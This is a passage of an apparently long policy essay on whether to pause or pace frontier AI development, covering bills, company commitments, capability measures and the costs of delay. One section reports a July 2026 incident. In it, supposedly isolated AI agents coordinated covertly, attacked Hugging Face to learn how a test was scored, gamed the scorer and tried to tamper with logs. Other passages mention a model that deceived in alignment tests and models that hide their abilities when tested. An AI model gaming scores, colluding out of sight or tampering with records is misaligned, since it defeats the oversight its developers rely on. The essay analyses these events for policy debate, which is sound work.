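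Read literally, the bill could ban models that companies sell now, although Casar says it would not pause all AI systems. The new agency could clarify some of this in its rules. But violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, or a "corporate death penalty" for companies, so Congress would first need to define much more clearly which systems are banned.

Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the bill's supporters, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses and take control in January (Parekh, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026), but President Trump would still have to sign any law.

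### What happened in July 2026

For years, the case for a pause rested mostly on things that no AI system had yet done. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, both sides had a real event to argue about.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the attack for METR after working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test and put each in a separate environment. About 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. A summary by Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with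 logs. According to a passage quoted in a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

The incident shows that a developer can lose control of agents before releasing them, and that supposedly isolated agents can combine their work. It also shows how much harm agents can cause by pursuing an aim as ordinary as a good score, without any plan to overthrow anyone.

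The incident does not show that the models had a lasting hidden objective, or how often agents would behave this way in normal use. OpenAI had told the models to hack, so hacking the wrong target was a smaller step than it would be for an agent doing a company's accounts. The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access and had six days, which is short for an incident involving more than 70,000 messages. They say that, except where noted, the company's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

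Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers should not train much stronger agents until they understand why the agents in these incidents behaved as they did. If containment can improve faster than the agents do, strict rules for internal testing might be enough without a pause.

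### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) says he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little use for the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. In his view, studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models give researchers plenty of relevant behaviour to study.

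This is a fair point about laboratory research. But the 2023 signatories also wanted shared safety rules and outside audits, and people could have worked on those without a more advanced model to examine. Three years later, the companies that signed the White House Accord are still hiring their auditors.

Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. AI has done a growing share of that work since about the summer of 2026, and if left unchecked, the process could move faster than people can understand the results. The second is the Hugging Face attack. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast assumes that capabilities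 keep growing quickly and the agents' behaviour doesn't improve.

The September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
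3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can check compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the plan's direction but wanted parts of it reassessed.

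Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, turns from promises to legislation and sets out five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, internal use or a training run if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
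3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic now grants voluntarily becomes compulsory for every frontier company.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** When a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, its developer must wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models.
5. **Pacing.** An agency blocks models that reach set levels of capability without matching progress in safety and security.

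Parekh notes that the power to block training, combined with pacing, comes close to a licence to train. This combination is much stronger than anything in California's SB 53. Amodei also wants a well-defined procedure that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A government can restrict a model without such a procedure, as happened in June when a secret letter took Fable 5 offline.

Amodei still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which leaves the decision with Anthropic.

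In practice the fifth principle could halt any company's next model, so the disagreement with people who want a pause is partly about whether development should continue by default. Amodei's plan lets a company continue until a model reaches a threshold and only then requires it to show that its safety work has kept up, while a pause would require companies to stop first.

They also disagree about how long the safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects it to take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The group would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.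 In July, the group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Neither side can prove its estimate, but someone unsure which is right has a reason to prefer a slowdown that governments can extend over one that ends on a fixed date.

### What the companies have done by themselves

OpenAI has stopped some of its work twice since the Hugging Face attack. On August 18, as Axios reported that month, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds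 of an order. These repairs are useful, but no law required an outsider to check them before training resumed.

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision is probably the best evidence that a company's own tests can stop a valuable release. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to customers in November. Outsiders cannot tell from that release whether OpenAI removed the tendency to deceive or trained a model that shows less of it in tests.

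Anthropic announced several restraints in Amodei's November essay, and news reports sometimes confuse them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a release delay. But the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* is about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Separately, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

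Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since Amodei is measuring what Anthropic gives up and Lifland is measuring how much time the world gains. That gain is small because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models while the large training run waits, and what they learn should make the later run more productive.

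A rule that applies to every new model does more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow. Lifland estimates the effect of keeping such a rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

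| Waiting period for each new model | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures come from a forecasting model that has to predict how fast AI will improve itself. Nobody has observed this beyond its early stages, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. The estimates for 60 to 90 days also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The comparison is more informative than the exact numbers. A two-week wait before each AI model is used in research could delay full automation several times longer than a six-week wait before one training run.

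The pause could still be worth far more than 2 or 3 days of delay if Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop someone from stealing its next model. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it does. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was simply moving to the next stage as usual. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators, who according to CyberScoop come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, could settle the question if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

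Voluntary cooperation can also stop at any time. White reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing the same month that Amodei called for more outside scrutiny.

### How to measure a limit

Any agreement to stop at a certain level of capability needs a way to tell when a model has reached it. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure called perplexity. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

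Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the pieces that did come next, its perplexity is

1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three pieces of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so a limit on capability would forbid a perplexity below some number.

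Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because it takes little compute to calculate, tends to fall fairly smoothly as developers train larger models on more data, and does not depend on a set of test questions that models may soon answer perfectly.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

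These objections are strong. A developer could game the perplexity measure by making a model's probabilities less confident. If the model gives the right word a probability of 80% each time, its perplexity is 1.25. If the developer lowers that probability to 50%, the perplexity rises to 2 and the model looks weaker, even though the right word is still its first choice. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the limit would therefore have a strong reason to do more reinforcement learning, which would be unfortunate given the lengths agents went to in July to get a good score.

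Perplexity also does not measure how people use the model. It is the same whether one copy runs alone or 1,200 work together, and it does not change when the model is connected to better software tools.

Other measures have different gaps. Regulators can count the computation used in training, as the European Union does, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount. Tests of a model's abilities are a more direct measure of what people worry about, but a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. An agency could instead limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage.

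Amodei considered a limit on research computing but prefers capability thresholds, because they give companies a reason to make their models safer. Lifland prefers the limit. With thresholds, an agency has to decide whether safety has kept up with capability, and Lifland sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Inspectors can measure computing power without judging safety, but a limit on it doesn't reward companies for being careful.

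For a short pause, the measurement can be less precise. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could make companies use all their computing power for inference, which means running existing models rather than improving them. Customers would keep their current models, and inspectors would look for computers doing anything other than inference. Companies could still improve the software around a model, so its users might see some progress.

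A perplexity limit would be most useful as an early warning. If a model crosses the limit, outside evaluators should examine it closely, but a company should not be able to cite high perplexity as evidence of safety. OpenAI's proposal also has no enforcer. Parekh observes that it gives governments no role, while Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run.

### Should companies set their own pace?

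In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that commercial ambition comes first. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Karpf notes that Amodei's concern was not great enough to delay the sale. The Associated Press reported in November that the share offering had become the largest on record.

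Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people with similar skills and far higher pay, in a company that advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf expects many evaluators to apply for those jobs. He instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that depended on fees from the energy company Enron and failed to stop its fraud.

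Much of this criticism is right about voluntary evaluators. In his November essay, Amodei answers part of it by proposing to make evaluators compulsory and give the government power to block training. He also opposes a federal law that would block most stronger state laws, and says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both positions, though he considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice woefully inadequate.

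Karpf also complains that Amodei's proposals would impose on rivals what Anthropic already does. A rule can benefit the company that suggests it and still be a good rule. One way to judge such a rule is to ask whether it could ever stop that company's own product. Requiring what Anthropic already does might never stop one of its products, but an agency with the power to refuse its next training run could.

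Casar claims more broadly that relying on companies' voluntary commitments and their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is slightly overstated, since American carmakers also certify their own products. But they certify them against government standards, while AI companies currently write most of the standards themselves.

Voluntary pauses still have some value while Congress decides. OpenAI could stop its training in September without waiting for a hearing, and its staff knew about problems that no regulator could have seen. But a company that pauses alone gives its competitors an advantage, which limits how long it can wait. A law can remove that competitive pressure between companies in the same country.

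### What would a pause be for?

Amodei's question about 2023 applies to any pause, since waiting is worth little if nobody uses the time well.

A pause could give people time for more than research. Legislators could set up an agency, security teams could protect models against theft, and voters could have some say in what companies build. The AI Futures Project wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Each of these reasons can justify a delay even if the laboratories discover nothing, but they suggest different end dates. Setting up an agency takes perhaps a year or two, while nobody knows how long an international negotiation would last.

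Outside researchers could also follow a fairly specific plan to study the July attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the steps METR thinks they would need to take to explain the agents' behaviour. They would run the same models in similar situations to try to reproduce it. They would also read complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. For a more thorough study, they would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

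This would be far more informative than another year of ordinary tests, because it could show which part of the training taught the agents to behave as they did. If the behaviour disappeared when one kind of task was removed from the training, every developer would have something to fix. If nothing made it disappear, that would be a reason to extend the pause.

However, removing data and looking for a change requires retraining models. A pause on all training above some size would block the best experiment available that could help justify ending the pause. The rules would need an exception for safety research, and outside evaluators would have to make sure companies didn't use it to build their next product.

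There is still a reasonable argument for delaying a pause, since more capable models may teach researchers more about the dangers, and clearer evidence of danger would make more people willing to accept a long pause. Many people who reject an unconditional pause would support one that begins when a model crosses an agreed danger threshold. But self-improving AI could cross that threshold before anyone has agreed on a test for it or given an agency the power to act on the result. In 2026, employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking for the ability to slow development when necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz supports the request because building that ability requires cooperation between companies, and eventually governments, that they can't arrange at the last minute.

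## What would restriction cost in lives, growth and competition?

A pause, a refusal or a required fallback can hurt people even when it works as its supporters intend. If a regulator refuses a product that would have saved lives, people go on dying in car crashes and of missed tumours, and hardly anyone connects their deaths with the refusal. Officials can expect more blame for approving a dangerous product, because its victims can be identified and legislators want to know who signed the approval. Officials may therefore demand more evidence than is good for the public.

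This objection only requires an AI system to be better than whatever people would use instead, even if the system is unsafe or nobody understands it. AI-supported screening seems to have met that standard in the Swedish mammography trial. Driverless cars are a useful test of the argument because researchers have estimated how much harm waiting would do, and a large fleet now has a crash record to compare with the estimate.

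### Waiting for better driverless cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared a policy that allows driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they compared the policies in 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast the cars improve.

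Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes passages reporting that the permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in every combination the researchers tried over 30 years. The 30-year difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

Very little of the benefit of adopting self-driving cars early comes from the first 10% improvement in safety. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015. If cars that were 10% safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would prevent about 350 deaths a year. If cars that were 75% safer drove half of all miles, they would prevent about 13,000. Early adoption saves lives mainly by making the safer cars available sooner, as companies improve their software with experience on the road. If they could learn as fast from simulation or from tests with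 a safety driver, waiting would lead to far fewer extra deaths. Early adoption could also backfire. Cruise lost its permits over one badly handled crash, and a worse one might have set back the whole industry.

All this was hypothetical in 2017, but by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

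| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo had only three serious crashes, so luck could have affected the count. Even allowing for that, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The company did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and anyone can download the data. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Old cars explain little of the difference, though, because a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for people driving recent models.

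The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. It also covers too few miles to show whether the cars prevent deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have about three over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo had none, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate.

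It is now fairly easy to estimate how many serious injuries would result if regulators refused to allow driverless cars. In an earlier update, when its fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo calculated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, if regulators had taken the fleet off the road for a year and its passengers had used ordinary cars, there would have been about 45 more serious-injury crashes, and the people hurt would not have known that the decision had affected them.

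That is a strong argument against waiting for perfection, but a weaker one against demanding evidence. In California, Waymo had to go through the staged permits described earlier, and it says it checks each software release against its own safety case. On serious injuries, its cars already seem to be safer than RAND's stricter thresholds require, so regulators did not have to choose between allowing cars barely safer than human drivers and allowing none. They let Waymo demonstrate its cars' performance in a small fleet before expanding to a large one.

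### What drug regulators have learned about delay

Medicine has a longer record of both mistakes. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because the company's evidence was weak. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, nearly all in countries that had allowed its sale. In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe.

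In 1962, the United States began requiring drug makers to prove that new drugs worked before selling them. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had since fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained from the law. Critics replied that the decline began before the law and that many of the drugs that never reached the market would not have worked.

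A cleaner comparison comes from 1992, when drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster decisions saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

This may be too favourable to speed. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, and FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If half of those patients lost one year of life each, Vioxx alone took away 44,000 to 70,000 years of life. However, a slower review might also have approved Vioxx, since the clearest evidence against it came from later trials.

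The right level of caution also depends on the disease. Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. It found that the best threshold was about 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no effective treatment, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By this measure, the FDA is much too strict on pancreatic cancer drugs and slightly too lenient on prostate cancer drugs.

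An AI regulator could apply that idea by accepting weaker evidence for a diagnostic tool in a clinic with no specialist than in a hospital with several. The idea works less well for a frontier model. Drug trials measure benefit and harm in the same patients, and a dangerous drug mostly hurts people who take it. Nobody has measured the benefits of the next frontier model, and it could harm people who never use it.

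### Effects on investment

Economists have used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in 2018, to measure how technology regulation affects new companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear, and that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones.

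Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French labour rules that begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. Companies just below that size avoided growing past it and innovated less. They estimated that the rules acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by about 5%.

These effects are large enough to take seriously, but the studies count apps, investments and patents, not their value to people. An app that closed because it could no longer sell its users' data counts as a loss, even though its users may be better off. GDPR and the French rules also apply to an enormous number of ordinary businesses, while a limit on the largest training runs would apply to perhaps a dozen. The studies are therefore a better guide to what would happen if every company that used AI had to write a safety case than to what a frontier pause would do. They are little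 help with the pause because it would stop certain work altogether instead of making it somewhat more expensive.

Delays may harm frontier developers more than paperwork does. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts. He adds that nobody will build $100 billion data centres if the government lets only 100 companies use a model.

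Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that a moratorium would rescue AI bosses by removing their competition. Both complaints can be right. If a developer has six months to earn back a model's cost and the government delays that model alone by six weeks, the developer loses nearly a quarter of its time. If the government delays every developer's next model by six weeks, the models already on sale get six more weeks before better ones replace them.

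### What a pause would cost the economy

Companies are building data centres partly for models that do not exist yet, so a pause on development would put some of that construction at risk. If the lost construction would have added 0.3% to US output, which is a little over $30 trillion a year, the loss would be roughly $100 billion a year. A fall in technology shares would add to it. Stopping the construction boom would be painful, but the construction is worthwhile only if people eventually benefit from the data centres.

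The benefits of AI come partly from models already on sale and partly from models nobody has built yet. A pause in development would take away almost none of the benefit of existing models. That benefit might even grow during a pause, because companies usually need years to reorganise their work around a new technology, and they have had current models for only months.

Critics of a pause often fail to distinguish existing AI systems from stronger future ones. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that a pause would stop medical breakthroughs, young people's new businesses and improvements in farming and government services. His main medical example is a set of viruses that Stanford researchers designed with AI, which quickly killed bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus. But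 those researchers, like the other people in his examples, used a system that already exists. A pause on stronger models would not stop them from using it, although a broadly worded law might.

Londoño has a better argument about security. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they found routes that defenders had believed closed. Attackers with somewhat weaker models and plenty of staff might have found them too. He concludes that defenders need the best models to stay ahead and that a pause would let attackers catch up. This is a real drawback of restriction, but it depends on who gets the models. Releasing a model only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, keeps much of the benefit.

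The next generation's value is much harder to estimate. Today's models are a poor guide to it, because a model that greatly accelerated medical research would be worth far more than one that drafts letters faster. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, also for Cato, thinks there are better ways to balance the risks without shutting down innovation. For frontier AI, that depends on whether the milder measures work, and runtime monitors, outside tests and human reviewers all have the gaps described in earlier sections.

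### Would restriction protect the largest companies?

Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics fear a slowdown would consolidate the power of the frontier companies just as others are trying to catch up. Fortune (2026) reports a harsher charge from former White House AI adviser David Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", here meaning frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

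A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for a small firm than for a large one. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $100 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) argues that differences among the privacy laws of more than 20 American states are hardest on small firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after GDPR took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated.

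Legislators can avoid most of this by exempting small developers, as California did by applying its strictest duties to large ones. They can't do much about the cost of training, which already keeps most companies away from the frontier. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that the industry will become less competitive anyway because of its supply chain and cost structure. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, treats this as less of a problem, because the industry is highly innovative with only a few companies and the hope of market power can itself encourage innovation.

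A licence and a pause affect competition differently, but the critics also tend to treat them as the same thing. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* likens the senator's proposal to the "License Raj", India's old system of business permits, which favoured large firms with lawyers and friends in government. A permit system can do that, but a cap on capability holds back the leading companies first. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) notes that open-source and Chinese competitors trail those companies by only a few months. If the leaders stopped at today's level and the others caught up, the lead would be gone within the year.

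The objection that regulation entrenches the leading companies applies most to expensive approval procedures that let those companies carry on, and least to a halt that stops the leaders too. Amodei's plan contains some of each. Karpf distrusts the plan but still wants regulation, because he thinks a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investment would produce the worst results.

### Who gets to use a restricted model?

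Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing of models would concentrate power and knowledge. Licensed companies would have full access to the most capable systems, and everyone else would have a limited version or nothing. Howard thinks that if AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing believe, this is a frightening amount of power to give to a few companies and the governments that oversee them. Fewer outsiders would also be able to study the models and find their faults. He would regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

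The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* applies this argument to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to release its Mythos model only to selected users. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Swanson (2026) calls a partnership between government and the big AI companies in the name of safety "the ultimate threat". He would rather rely on competition between open and closed models.

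Openness carries a risk that Howard's alternative does not remove. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can withdraw them. Regulators can enforce a rule about harmful uses against someone with a downloaded copy only after the harm is done, if at all, and that may be too late if the model can help make a biological weapon.

Still, Howard identifies a defect in any rule that restricts only release. The developer can keep using the model internally to write software, do research and build its successor, while the public has no access to it. A limit on development avoids this because nobody gets the stronger model. Regulators who restrict release can reduce the imbalance by also limiting internal use and giving outside researchers enough access to publish independent findings.

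### Stored-up computing power

Another objection is that a pause might only delay progress and then lead to a sudden jump. Chips and research methods would keep improving during the pause, so the first models after it could be far more capable than the last ones before it. People in the field call this unused capacity an "overhang". Society would also have missed the chance to get used to the models in between.

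Suppose the computing power used in the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year. If companies kept buying chips at the same rate during a two-year pause, the first run after the pause could use 16 times as much computing power as the last run before it. Without the pause, developers would have made that increase in two fourfold steps and could have examined a model after the first.

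The jump would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips, and a company barred from training larger models has less reason to buy them. If spending stayed level and chips became 40% better each year, the first training run after a two-year pause would be only about twice as large as the last one before it. But data centres also run existing models for customers. The AI Futures Project's idea of moving all computing power to that work would keep data centres busy and could give companies a reason to build more, so a government that chose this kind of pause would have to expect an overhang.

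Regulators could deal with the overhang by lifting the pause in steps. For example, the first new run could be at most four times as large as the last, and the next could start only after outsiders had evaluated the result. Each step would need capability tests as well as a size limit, because better methods let developers get a more capable model from the same amount of computing. The overhang is therefore a strong objection to a pause like the one proposed in 2023, which set a minimum length but no limit on what came next, and a much weaker objection to a pause with a controlled ending. Even a well-run pause can't last forever, though, because watching a few large data centres would no longer be enough if ordinary computers could train or run a dangerous model.

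### The case that delay kills people now living

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a broader claim about the harm of delay than defenders of driverless cars do. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and Bostrom thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where refusing the operation is also dangerous.

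The simplest version of the argument takes one line. People alive today have about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If launching it has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the gain were only 20 years, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to 33%.

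Bostrom's 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and he does not recommend accepting that much risk. The rest of the paper adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger. In his model, launching early usually makes sense if the risk is already low, or if research is so slow that waiting achieves little. The longest waits are best when progress is fairly slow but still useful. Never launching is best if the risk is extremely high and research makes no difference.

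He then divides the wait into the time before developers have such a system and the time after. Safety research should speed up once the system exists, because researchers can study it directly, and slow down again after they solve the easier problems. In many scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. Tests help if the people in charge are willing to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones.

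Bostrom's model makes short delays look worse than they are, overstating deaths during the first year or two of waiting by a factor of about three. For simplicity, Bostrom gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to match the average of 40 remaining years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to 62 million a year, or about 1 person in 130.

If success would bring very long lives, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance of success multiplied by the share of people who would die that year. If the risk is now 20%, a year's wait would have to reduce it by 2 percentage points at the death rate Bostrom assumes, but by only 0.6 at the actual rate. Cures would also need time to pass trials and reach people, so delaying the launch by a year might not add a full year of deaths at first.

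Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. This is the larger omission, since extinction would also prevent every later generation. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a final judgement would have to include other important factors. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* argued that when future people count equally, making technology safe matters more than making it fast, however great the losses from delay. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the newer paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and finds that position abhorrent.

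People who count only those alive today can also disagree about when to launch. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds. Someone who thinks that about 70 years is a full life, and that more years add little, should prefer a much later date. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between a doubled lifespan and immediate death, and his models allow for some of this caution. He also says that the analysis does not by itself imply any policy, since a badly designed pause could push AI work into the military or require oppressive enforcement.

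### When is a delay worth its cost?

Suppose that a new system would save b lives a year, that a regulator delays it for T years, and that the catastrophe the regulator fears would kill H people. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by more than

bT / H

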